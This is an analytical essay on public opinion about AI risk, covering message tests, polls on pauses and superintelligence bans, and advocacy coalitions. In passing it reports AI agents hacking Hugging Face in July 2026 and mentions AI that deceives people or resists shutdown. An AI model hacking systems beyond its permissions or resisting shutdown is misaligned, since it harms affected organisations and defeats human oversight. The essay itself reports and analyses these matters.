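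Extinction may also have scored low because its messages happened to be poorly worded. Its low scores in most demographic groups don't rule this out, because every group saw the same three extinction messages. Trippenbach and colleagues kept the messages similar in length and found that theme mattered more than tactic, but they acknowledge that they could test only a few of the possible wordings. The result for messages about children is more certain, because all three scored well and their scores varied least.

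Recent news could also have affected the ranking. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that global security fears raised the scores for weapons of mass destruction, and that inflation and living costs raised those for jobs. A test in a different month might have produced a different order, though extinction was so far from the top that it probably would not have come first.

### Why might extinction be hard to campaign on?

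Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. One comes from terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of death protect their self-esteem and worldview by playing down or rejecting the threatening information. On this account, people notice a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" and then dismiss it.

People tend to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling (exponential growth bias). Few people would guess that a quantity that doubles every month will be about 4,000 times larger after a year. Scenarios such as *AI 2027*, in which AI speeds up its own development, may therefore feel unrealistic even to readers who follow each step.

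The last explanation is the self-reference effect. People remember and engage with information better when they can connect it to their own lives, and nobody has experienced a machine takeover. Under the related availability heuristic, people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. A parent can imagine a teenager becoming attached to a chatbot, and has probably seen news stories about it.

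These explanations are plausible, but Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of them applies to AI. Some of the explanations also fit their own results poorly. If fear of death were the main obstacle, messages about weapons of mass destruction should have done poorly, yet they did better than messages about inequality. Messages about children should have done poorly too, since focus group participants linked the subject with the suicides of Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer, but they did very well. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, extinction headlines made people take AI's dangers more seriously, whereas a defensive reaction should have made them take the dangers less seriously.

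The self-reference effect does not easily explain how older people responded. People aged 65 and over responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children, although most of them have retired and their children have grown up. They were presumably thinking of other people's jobs and children, so concern for others explains their response better than self-interest does.

The lack of familiar examples may be the strongest explanation, and also the one most likely to go out of date. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss an obvious counterexample, the 1983 film *The Day After*, which changed opinions about nuclear war although no such war had happened. They reply that audiences knew about Hiroshima and that many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If so, warnings about uncontrolled AI should become more persuasive once people know of a real case.

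That may have started to happen. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July and August, the research firm Engagious tested messages about AI risk on conservative and liberal focus groups, whose participants used dials to register their reactions. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one narrative in favour of safety rules worked with men and women of both ideologies. The narrative starts with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then covers the Hugging Face incident, and finally turns to future catastrophes.

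This is the most favourable evidence from 2026 for including catastrophe in a message to the general public, but it is weak evidence for a message about extinction alone. Focus groups are small and not random samples of voters. Participants could also have approved solely because of the material about jobs and children. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to receive the narrative with or without its ending.

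### What prompted action in Britain?

Social Change Lab's trial of March 2026 comes closer to testing mobilisation. It was a randomised, preregistered study of 3,467 British adults, who read about harms from AI and then said how willing they were to act. They could also sign a petition for AI regulation. A forum summary of the trial gives some of the results as an index:

| Harm | Mobilisation index |
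|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 100 |
| Job loss | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The summary gives no formula for the scores, but a top score of exactly 100 suggests that Social Change Lab scaled the other harms against the most mobilising one. Extinction scored lowest, at 14, which does not mean that 14% of people would act to prevent it. That score also shows that Social Change Lab cannot simply have set the weakest harm at zero. The zero point might be a group that read no warning, or the index might combine several measures.

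An index can make small differences look large. In an invented example, 24% of people sign a petition after reading no warning and 28% sign after reading about the environment. If the index sets those two results at 0 and 100, a score of 14 for the extinction warning corresponds to 24.6% signing. Extinction would then trail the environment by 86 index points but only 3.4 percentage points.

The trial may have been too small to detect a gap like that. Social Change Lab proposed eight conditions when it sought funding on Manifund, a website where donors back projects. If the final trial kept that number, each condition had about 430 people. With about a quarter of people signing, a difference between two groups would have to be about 6 percentage points to be statistically significant.

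More than a quarter of all participants signed the petition, which shows that many people will take a small action when someone puts it in front of them. But the total does not show which warning led to the most signatures. The breakdown of signatures by harm would be more informative than the index, which combines signatures with stated willingness. Signing a petition during a survey is also much easier than going to a meeting or writing to a member of parliament. In its proposal, Social Change Lab identifies the risk that messages which succeed in a controlled setting may fail to mobilise people outside it.

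Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, an article about a protest in London, reports that other research by Social Change Lab found autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. But environmental harm was the most mobilising topic in the trial. This may be because people have a much clearer idea of how to oppose a data centre than a weapon that chooses its own targets, even if they find the weapon more frightening.

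### Does anger make people act?

According to the forum summary, anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial. Present harms and concern for other people also helped turn worry into action. That would explain why warnings about extinction did badly, because extinction lies in the future and may make people feel more fear or disbelief than anger.

However, the trial randomly assigned warnings, not emotions. People who already resented technology companies may have been both angrier about whatever they read and more willing to sign a petition. In that case, anger would predict signing without causing it. A better test would warn everyone about the same harm but blame it on a company in one version and bad luck in the other.

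The finding also matches what Social Change Lab already believed. In a June 2025 article for Waging Nonviolence, a publication about social movements, the organisation listed five ingredients of a successful movement. It put grievance first and called anger the most obvious ingredient. Preregistration partly protects against researchers finding what they expect, but a replication by researchers who don't hold this theory would be more convincing.

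In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and recorded whether they signed petitions on Change.org. They found that people knew little about AI and were widely pessimistic about it, and they concluded that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people. Neighbours who vote differently can unite in anger at a company that wants to build a data centre, but anger at a party will put off its supporters.

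### Why did jobs lead one test and trail in the other?

The two tests' results differ less than they first appear to, since jobs scored well above extinction in both. Jobs came first in the American test, but its six themes did not include environmental harm. If Trippenbach and colleagues had included messages about data centres or water use, jobs might not have come first. In the British test, jobs scored below environmental harm but above relationships.

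The tests also involved different tasks. Someone comparing four short messages can reasonably call the one about jobs the most compelling because it describes the most serious or most believable problem. Someone deciding whether to act also has to consider what good it would do. In the focus groups of Trippenbach and colleagues, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw losing their own as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. That attitude would produce a high score for jobs in MaxDiff and a lower one in a test of action.

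The British petition's content may have affected the results. It called for regulation of AI, which is a natural response to pollution or unsafe products. Someone worried about unemployment might prefer better benefits or free training and see little connection between those and the petition.

Differences between the countries could explain some of the gap. Americans are more likely to lose their health insurance along with their job, and weaker labour protections give them more reason to fear dismissal. The tests also took place months apart. Participants in the British trial wrote about child safety with much more anger in the week when the scandal over Grok's "undressed" images peaked. Neither test provides a permanent ranking of what moves people.

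### Can these results explain 2025?

The results of Hoes and Gilardi allow a rough estimate of how much extinction stories could have changed opinion. In March 2025, 49% of Americans told YouGov that they were not very or not at all concerned about AI ending the human race. Suppose about half of them, or 25% of all adults, were one step short of "somewhat concerned", and that extinction headlines moved a quarter of those people up a step. The share who were concerned would then rise by

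$$0.25 \times 0.25 \approx 6 \text{ points}$$

That is as large as the actual rise between March and June, but it would require every adult to have read several such headlines shortly before the June poll. If only one in five had, the rise would be just over one point. The calculation also treats a rating of what AI could do as if it were a rating of concern. So extinction stories probably contributed to the fear of extinction in 2025, but ordinary news coverage is unlikely to have produced the whole increase unless people saw it repeatedly and the effects added up.

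The effects of the headlines might add up or fade within days. Hoes and Gilardi questioned people straight after they saw the headlines, so the experiments cannot show which. Their control group had also lived through the extinction warnings of 2023, so the experiments measured the effect of a little more exposure, not of hearing the idea for the first time.

The tests of action are even weaker evidence about what drove concern in 2025, because they compare messages that researchers chose, not the ones people came across in daily life. A weak warning that appears on every news site can change more minds than a strong one that few people see. Jobs were the most compelling subject in the American test, but worry about losing them stayed about level.

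The results by age suggest that the American test is a particularly poor guide to opinion change. The oldest respondents reacted most strongly to messages about jobs and children, but expectations about AI barely changed among people over 65 and worsened most among adults under 30. People aged 18 to 24 ranked existential risk higher than most other groups did, which slightly supports the catastrophic explanation, but they still placed it fourth of the six themes.

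## Did unease become support for limits on superintelligence?

Most Americans supported limits on advanced AI in 2025 and 2026, but most had also supported them in 2023, so the unease of 2025 probably didn't create that support. That unease may have strengthened demand for regulation in general, which grew in YouGov's polls between December 2024 and April 2026. The evidence that support for a pause or a ban grew is much weaker.

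### Four demands that headlines merge

A person can want stricter rules on deepfakes without wanting AI to develop more slowly. Someone else may accept slower progress in exchange for safety rules but see no need to stop. A supporter of a temporary pause may be happy for companies to build superintelligence once the pause ends. Headline writers often combine all these people with those who want a ban on superintelligence until developers can show it is safe, and report one majority for limits on AI.

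Much of the polling on pauses and bans comes from groups that favour strict limits. The main survey of 2025, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates caution, surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* describes a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, on a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar.

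The pollsters who asked about rules have been more neutral. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked whether the government had done enough. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a survey that Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that works on American technological competitiveness. Any influence that partner had on the questions would probably have favoured faster AI development.

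| Demand | What people supported | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| General regulation | The view that government is not doing enough to regulate AI (Quinnipiac University, cited by the Future of Life Institute) | Apr 2025 | 69% |
| | The view that government has done "too little" to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | Feb–Mar 2026 | 65% |
| Safety rules at the cost of speed | Keeping rules for safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly" (Vigers and Lall) | 2025 | 80% |
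| | A focus on safety review over a focus on AI's opportunities (AI Policy Institute) | Jun 2026 | 69% |
| A pause | An "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe (Future of Life Institute) | Sep–Oct 2025 | 64% |
| | A bill to pause advanced AI for a time and ban superintelligence permanently (Common Dreams) | Sep 2026 | 68% |
| A ban until safe | No superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever (Future of Life Institute) | Sep–Oct 2025 | 64% |
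| | No AI smarter than humans until companies can demonstrate control (AI Policy Institute) | Jun 2026 | 82% |

Supporting regulation in general commits people to very little. In Gallup's survey, 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules, but only 54% thought the US government should write them, and nearly as many (53%) wanted companies to draw up shared rules. Democrats and Republicans also disagree more about the government's role than about safety. Annenberg found that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little, a gap of 24 points. On Gallup's question about safety and speed, the gap was only nine points (88% and 79%).

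Urgency is also easy to express in a poll. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77% of voters in a May 2026 Fox News poll called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Yet AI ranks near the bottom when voters choose the country's most important issues.

### What did the Future of Life Institute's poll find?

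Bryson Gillette, a communications firm, surveyed 2,000 American adults for the institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025, through text messages and an online panel. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the definitions that people read. "Expert-level AI" performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman AI" significantly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. People also read that supporters expected enormous benefits from superhuman AI and that critics warned of extreme risks. Then they chose how each kind should be developed:

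| How AI should be developed | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | 30% |
| Not until it is proven safe and controllable | 40% | about 34% |
| An answer that Bryson Gillette classed as "ambiguous" | 22% | 16% |
| Through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |
| Not sure (the remainder) | about 4% | about 4% |

The headline figure of 64% adds the 30% who said "never" to the 34% who said "not until". Adding them is reasonable if the question is whether companies should build superhuman AI now, since both groups think they should not. But if scientists proved it safe, only the 30% would still clearly object, and up to 66% might accept it. The same answers could have supported a headline that two-thirds of Americans are open to safe superhuman AI.

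The institute also reports that only 5% support "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". That 5% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible. Another 11% or 12% chose development through normal business processes, which arguably describes the status quo better.

Answers to separate policy questions show that people use these categories loosely. In the same survey, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64% supported an immediate pause, so at least 37% supported both, although development can't continue slowly and stop at the same time. Many of them were probably expressing a general wish for caution. The 64% who supported a pause are not necessarily the same people as the 64% who opposed superhuman AI, because the figures come from different questions.

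The order of the questions may have raised support for limits. Participants rated a series of risks, including human extinction, and Bryson Gillette's report presents those ratings before the question about development. If the questionnaire followed the same order, participants had just been thinking about extinction when they answered that question.

Opposition to superhuman AI was higher among people who knew more about what AI can do. Of those who scored high on a test of their knowledge of AI's current abilities, 72% answered "never" or "not until" when asked about superhuman AI, compared with 49% of those who scored low. However, the test covered AI's ability to deceive people and to resist being shut down. People who follow warnings about AI are more likely to know about those abilities, so the test partly measured exposure to the warnings.

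### The Superintelligence Statement

The Future of Life Institute published its poll on 19 October 2025 and its *Statement on Superintelligence* three days later. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. This is closer to the poll's "not until" answer than to "never", but it adds public support as a condition.

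The signatories came from unusually varied backgrounds. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* names Prince Harry and Meghan Markle, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the Pope's AI adviser Paolo Benanti, and the former national security officials Mike Mullen and Susan Rice. Five Nobel laureates and the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton also signed.

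More than 2,000 people signed the open letter on the day it came out, according to The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction*. The count later passed 50,000 and reached 71,390 by July 2026, including 5,000 signatures that the campaign group Ekō collected through the same petition. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

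Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, reported that the institute's polling found that the public generally agreed with the Statement. The institute has an interest in this result, because if public support is a condition for lifting the ban, evidence that the public objects is a reason to keep it. However, its poll was more careful than most, since it described both sides and let people choose between several positions.

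### Was support already high in 2023?

If growing unease in 2025 had turned into support for limits, support should have been lower before then. The available comparisons mostly suggest otherwise:

| View | 2023 | 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI development should slow down | 72% (AI Policy Institute, Aug) | 66% (Ipsos, Mar 2026) |
| Companies should pause some AI development | 57% to 61%, for six months (YouGov, Apr) | 64%, until it is proven safe (Future of Life Institute, 2025) |
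| Nobody should build superintelligence, at least for now | 63% (AI Policy Institute, Sep) | 64% (Future of Life Institute, 2025) |
| AI is developing too fast | 49% (AIMS survey) | 63% (Pew, Feb 2026) |

Both figures on slowing down come from Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a compilation by an advocacy group. The 2023 figure on superintelligence comes from a YouGov poll of 1,118 voters for the AI Policy Institute. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* says the question was about regulation to prevent such AI from ever existing. That is stricter than "not until proven safe", so a fair comparison might show some growth in support. But the 30% who chose "never" in 2025 are less than half of that 63%, which suggests that many people agree to prevent superintelligence only when they aren't offered a conditional answer.

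The view that AI is moving too fast is the only one that seems to have become much more common. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023, 49% thought development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine, 2.5% thought it was too slow and 19% were uncertain. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), which used very similar options, reports 63% for too fast, 19% for fine, 2% for too slow and 16% for uncertain. Most of the increase is matched by a fall in the share who thought the pace was fine.

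Two surveys by different pollsters with different samples can't establish a trend or show when between 2023 and 2026 any change happened. But a change would fit the other findings. People may have become more worried about the speed of AI and keener on regulation, while support for a pause or a ban stayed near the level it had reached within a few months of ChatGPT's release.

### Are people with everyday worries as likely to want limits?

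A pollster could answer this directly by comparing support for a ban among people who worry mainly about jobs or children with support among people who worry mainly about extinction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll of 2,051 adults in September 2026, provides only part of that comparison. It found more worry about job losses among people who wanted to restrict AI than among others. This links an everyday worry to support for limits, but fear of extinction could be linked to it just as strongly.

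Totals from different polls give a useful bound. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos, published in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI. A month earlier, 68% of likely voters supported the Sanders–Casar bill. Even if everyone who saw a high risk of extinction supported the bill, they would make up at most

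$$\frac{33\%}{68\%} \approx 49\%$$

of its supporters. At least half of the bill's supporters therefore did not see a high risk of extinction, if the two samples represent the same public. Among Republicans, 24% saw a high risk and 63% supported the bill, so the share must be at least about three in five.

This makes it unlikely that fear of extinction alone explains support for a ban. It doesn't show that job worries explain that support, even though 65% saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs. Someone who rates the risk of extinction as "low" may still think it is too high to accept.

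The Future of Life Institute's poll also suggests that people don't distinguish much between reasons not to develop advanced AI. For superhuman AI, 66% called potential extinction a good reason, and 65% said the same about the concentration of power in whoever creates it. For expert-level AI, the figures were 61% for mass unemployment and 64% for systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways. The figures are close even though the dangers are very different, which looks more like general wariness than a considered objection to any one of them. But 67% also called solving major scientific challenges a good reason to build superhuman AI, so this wariness isn't simple hostility to AI.

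Negative expectations of AI rose most among adults under 30 in YouGov's polls, but young adults do not appear to be among the strongest supporters of limits. In the 2025 poll, 45% of the people who said "never" or "not until" for superhuman AI were 55 or over, while 39% of those content with normal or rapid development were aged 18 to 34. The AI Policy Institute found in June 2026 that 50% of voters under 35 preferred required safety reviews to voluntary ones, compared with 65% of all voters.

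These results are evidence against the idea that unease simply became support for limits, but the young people in the AI Policy Institute's poll may have been unusual. Only 41% of them were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of voters aged 65 and over. Pew found almost no such gap between its youngest and oldest groups that same month. Young adults could also have become more supportive of limits while still supporting them less than older adults did.

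Worry about jobs does not reliably lead to support for limits meant to protect them. The Argument found in its 2026 poll that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, except software engineering and manufacturing. Banning automation could raise prices or end services people already use, unlike banning superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet.

### How much does support fall when limits have a cost?

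Large majorities still choose caution when pollsters mention a drawback. In Gallup's survey, 80% accepted slower development in exchange for safety rules, and in the Fox News poll of December 2025, 8 in 10 voters put caution ahead of racing China. But 79% of Gallup's respondents also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% must have wanted both safety rules and a US lead.

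The costs in these questions are vague, however. "More slowly" could mean a delay of a month or twenty years. If pollsters told respondents that safety rules would postpone a cancer treatment by five years, or that China would build superintelligence first, fewer might accept the delay.

Measuring how much support falls when a question mentions the downsides of limits requires asking it both with and without them. The closest tests are from 2023. In YouGov's wording experiment, support for a six-month pause hardly changed when the question added AI's possible benefits. The AI Policy Institute also asked two versions of a question about slowing AI. In both, 72% preferred to slow down, but 8% preferred to speed up in the short version and 15% in the more detailed one. The extra detail seems to have moved undecided people towards speeding up without reducing the majority for slowing down.

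Offering voters a better alternative reduces support for a ban far more than either of those changes in wording did. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute polled voters on a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, to last until research proves them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. The institute concluded that voters who picked the ban were mostly rejecting a lack of rules.

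Voters in that survey also agreed by 82% to 8% that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. At least 48% of voters both agreed with that and preferred standards to a ban. Those positions are compatible, because the ban covered every system more powerful than today's, and the standards included measures to stop AI from evading human control. But the 82% came from an agree/disagree question, a format that tends to inflate agreement, and it doesn't mean that four in five voters would choose a ban over other options.

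Opposition to data centres fell less in a similar test. Support for banning a local data centre dropped 19 points, from 57% to 38%, when the alternative included rules for AI. Support for the ban on more powerful systems dropped 42 points. People may doubt that safety rules would reduce the noise or the electricity bills.

### Did the incidents of summer 2026 change opinion?

After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, several leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown. Their warnings were very prominent, but the polls show no clear increase in support for limits.

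The best comparison is between two probability samples, Pew's February survey and an AP-NORC poll. In Pew's survey, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% did, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (8 October 2026). Another 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% too slow.

Those answers add up to 99%, so almost nobody in the AP-NORC poll was unsure, compared with 16% in Pew's. Among people in Pew's survey who gave an opinion, 75% thought AI was moving too quickly. Undecided people who have to choose may settle on "about right", so opinion had not necessarily softened by October. But the comparison doesn't support the idea that the incidents increased the demand to slow down.

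Other polls don't change this conclusion. YouGov (2026) found in May, before the hack, that 71% thought AI was moving too fast. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September survey in which half of voters thought so. These figures vary so much that most of the variation must come from differences in wording and samples.

Polls on superintelligence are no clearer. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Bryson Gillette poll of 1,000 registered voters from late September 2026, in which 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI and 61% believed humans would keep little or no control over it. The 58% is lower than the 64% from the firm's 2025 survey, but the two figures are hard to compare because the 2025 survey offered the answer "not until it is proven safe" and included adults who were not registered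 to vote.

The 68% support for the Sanders–Casar bill is higher, perhaps partly because of what the bill would ban. Common Dreams says it targets AI that can both surpass human thinking and resist attempts to shut it down. People have much less reason to want AI that resists shutdown than AI that is merely very intelligent. The question also combined the permanent ban with a temporary pause, so we can't assume that all supporters favour both. In 2025, only 30% wanted superhuman AI never to exist.

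Common Dreams published the result one day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone, so the poll came too early to measure the effect of his warning. CBS News interviewed people after the warning, on 16–18 September, and found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

The incidents may have affected what people fear more than what they want done. In the October poll by ABC News and its partners, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, a larger share than for job losses or any other risk listed above. But without earlier results for the same question, it is impossible to tell how much of that concern came from the summer's news.

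### Signatures, bills and votes

Far fewer people have acted on these views than express them. If 64% of American adults oppose building superhuman AI for now, about 170 million people hold that view. Even if everyone who signed the Superintelligence Statement were American, its 71,390 signatures would be only one for every 2,400 of those people. The statement still attracted about twice as many signatures as the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, which had more than 33,700 according to the AIMS article.

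Petitions get few signatures partly because few people come across them. In Social Change Lab's British trial, more than a quarter of participants signed a petition when shown one. Still, hardly anyone has sought out the Statement, though a person who feels strongly about superintelligence could find it in seconds.

The Sanders–Casar proposal became two companion bills in Congress, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. After the November midterms, Landes (2026) reported in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that both were still in committee. The pause would cover systems trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations, and violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Some of the 68% who liked the general idea might reject a bill with penalties that severe.

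Voters had more direct power over data centres. About 45 local measures on them appeared on ballots in November 2026, and about 33 restrictive ones passed, according to tracking that Landes cites. He says the main concerns behind those votes were utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Someone who votes against a data centre for those reasons may also want to ban superintelligence, but their vote doesn't show that. A company that loses such a vote can build the same data centre in another town and continue developing the same AI.

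## Did advocates deliberately join extinction warnings to everyday grievances?

Some advocates deliberately joined extinction warnings to everyday grievances, and they published their reasons. In November 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues recommended campaigning on jobs and children to win rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. But there is little sign of such a campaign in the first half of 2025, when YouGov's polls recorded most of the rise in negative expectations of AI.

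"Bundling" can mean several things, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the others. Campaigners may test messages about many harms and use whichever work best. They may form a coalition with groups that have other aims, such as unions or churches. They may list several harms in one appeal, as the Superintelligence Statement did by mentioning economic obsolescence and lost freedoms as well as extinction. Or separate groups may reach the same demand for their own reasons, which can look coordinated from outside. For example, a union and a charity that fears extinction may both want audits of AI companies without having spoken to each other.

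### A strategy set out in print

Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction warnings can't overcome AI's low salience. So they recommend starting with harms people already recognise, then directing the resulting pressure, which they call "policy demand", towards broad rules.

Trippenbach and colleagues' main example is suicides linked to chatbots. Anger about these deaths could lead lawmakers to require safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability for developers and protection for whistleblowers. All of these measures could also help prevent an AI system from escaping human control. They compare this with environmental policy, where worries about air quality, wildlife and energy security gradually merged into one political cause.

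They don't expect this to happen by itself. Lawmakers might settle for age limits on chatbots, which could calm the public without giving anyone the power to inspect AI systems. Campaigners would therefore have to keep presenting each harm as evidence that AI needs broader rules.

Trippenbach and colleagues also planned whom to approach. They used the Seismic Foundation's survey of five countries to pick out two groups as especially easy to mobilise. "Tech-Positive Urbanites", about 20 million people, use AI heavily and fear for their own jobs. "World Guardians", about 31 million, feel more secure at work but worry about future generations. Choosing audiences this way is routine in political campaigns, but it shows that the strategy was deliberate.

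Two American campaigners defended broad coalitions in *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a Transformer article about how the field concerned with preventing AI disasters could attract ordinary people. One of them, John Sherman, who runs the non-profit GuardRail Now, said that extinction was his primary concern but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". He wants campaigners to seek out people worried about their children or about data centres.

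Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing alliances for the advocacy group Humans First, had a different reason. He regards lost jobs, surveillance and harm to children as symptoms of the same problem that worries people who fear extinction, which is that investors and executives hold enormous power and answer to nobody. For him, jobs are part of the case itself, whereas on Sherman's reasoning a campaigner could stop talking about them if another subject led more people to worry about extinction.

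Humans First recruits from both sides of politics. Its director of conservative coalitions is Amy Kremer, a co-founder of Women for Trump, according to Spitfire News.

The Future of Life Institute has assembled an even broader alliance. In March 2026 it announced a "Pro-Human" statement of principles with conservative, progressive and civil society groups, according to a news item on its page *FLI launches multimillion dollar nationwide AI regulation campaign*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that the principles include keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable, and that labour unions and a conservative think tank signed them. Joe Allen of Humans First said that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, had invited him to a meeting in New Orleans and an earlier one in Manhattan, according to The Verge Today's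 *Pro human ai declaration fli*. The institute therefore deliberately organised at least part of this coalition.

### Early message tests were about extinction

AI safety groups were testing messages by 2023. Ben's Bites' *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy* summarises posts by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who is highly critical of these groups. According to her, the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory used surveys to find out which messages best convinced people that AI would cause human extinction. "Dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans, and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats.

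She describes those tests as a search for better ways to deliver the same warning. Seismic's October 2025 test compared extinction with jobs, children and other subjects, so its results could persuade campaigners to talk about something else. Social Change Lab's British trial had a similar design. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its proposal to donors on Manifund, Social Change Lab asked for $52,750 and promised to advise at least two major AI advocacy groups on messaging and strategy, so it meant the results to influence campaigns.

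In 2023 the Center for AI Safety deliberately kept its message narrow, with a 22-word statement on extinction. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the organisation, said that a menu of 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message, Columbia Journalism Review reported at the time. He was talking about remedies rather than harms, but extinction was also the only danger from AI that the statement named.

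### Some groups still lead with extinction

ControlAI, a British non-profit, has worked with creators on YouTube videos with titles such as "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible), says that ControlAI's three-person team persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians to publicly back AI safety measures. But the post advises campaigners to start with everyday harms when addressing the general public.

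Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) put extinction in the title of their book. In February 2026 the two met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices. Sanders had long campaigned against unaccountable billionaires, so the meeting brought together extinction fears and an economic grievance. But Yudkowsky and Soares didn't need to disguise their main concern to win his attention.

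PauseAI US falls somewhere in between. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, organising director Felix de Simone called the group a big tent for people with many different concerns, as long as they accept its proposed solutions.

The forum post suggests that warning of extinction is a poor way to draw a crowd. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, attracted about 300 people, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. But joining a march takes far more effort than signing a petition, and the Superintelligence Statement collected tens of thousands of signatures. Turnout at public meetings about data centres is better evidence for the post's claim, since some meetings drew so many people that they had to move outdoors.

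### Other groups had their own reasons

A planned coalition can be hard to tell from a coincidence. The leader of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a large union, helped draft the Pro-Human statement. She said the union and the Future of Life Institute had long been on "parallel tracks" without knowing it, The Verge Today reports. The dates support her account. In mid-2025, the AFT had already joined a coalition that criticised the Trump administration's AI plans as written "by and for tech billionaires", according to a statement from the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies technology companies' power.

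Conservative family groups also have a long-standing interest in some of these issues. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) describes a coalition that includes the Heritage Foundation, the Institute for Family Studies and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. The coalition planned to spend at least eight figures in 2026, partly on advertising featuring parents, creators and workers. Groups like these can object to chatbots that have sexual conversations with children whether or not they fear superintelligence.

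The largest independent opposition is local. By spring 2026, more than 800 community groups in 49 states were organising against data centres, more than double the number three months earlier, according to the forum post. They objected to water and power bills, noise and damage to the landscape. AI safety groups may welcome these allies, but there is no evidence that they created the opposition.

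### Who defeated the moratorium on state AI laws?

In 2025, Republican leaders in Congress proposed a moratorium that would have stopped states from regulating AI for up to ten years. On 1 July, 99 of the 100 senators voted to remove it from a budget bill. Opposition to the moratorium united people with very different concerns.

In his September 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht says that popular opposition reached senators mainly through the commentator Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. He thinks PauseAI contributed very little by comparison. He believes the opposition succeeded because senators saw it as genuine, and that they might have dismissed it if AI safety groups had spent the previous months organising the populist right.

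The arguments were mostly about everyday harms and the powers of the states. Blackburn objected to stopping states from protecting children, musicians and other creators, and conservatives before Congress had passed its own protections. Republican governors objected to losing the right to make their own laws. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene warned that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years, a concern that may or may not include loss of control.

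Bannon's motives were probably mixed, since he signed the Superintelligence Statement that October. Leicht's account also suits his argument that AI safety groups shouldn't build a movement, so he may understate their contribution. The margin of the vote overstates opposition to the moratorium, since even Ted Cruz, its leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once he had clearly lost.

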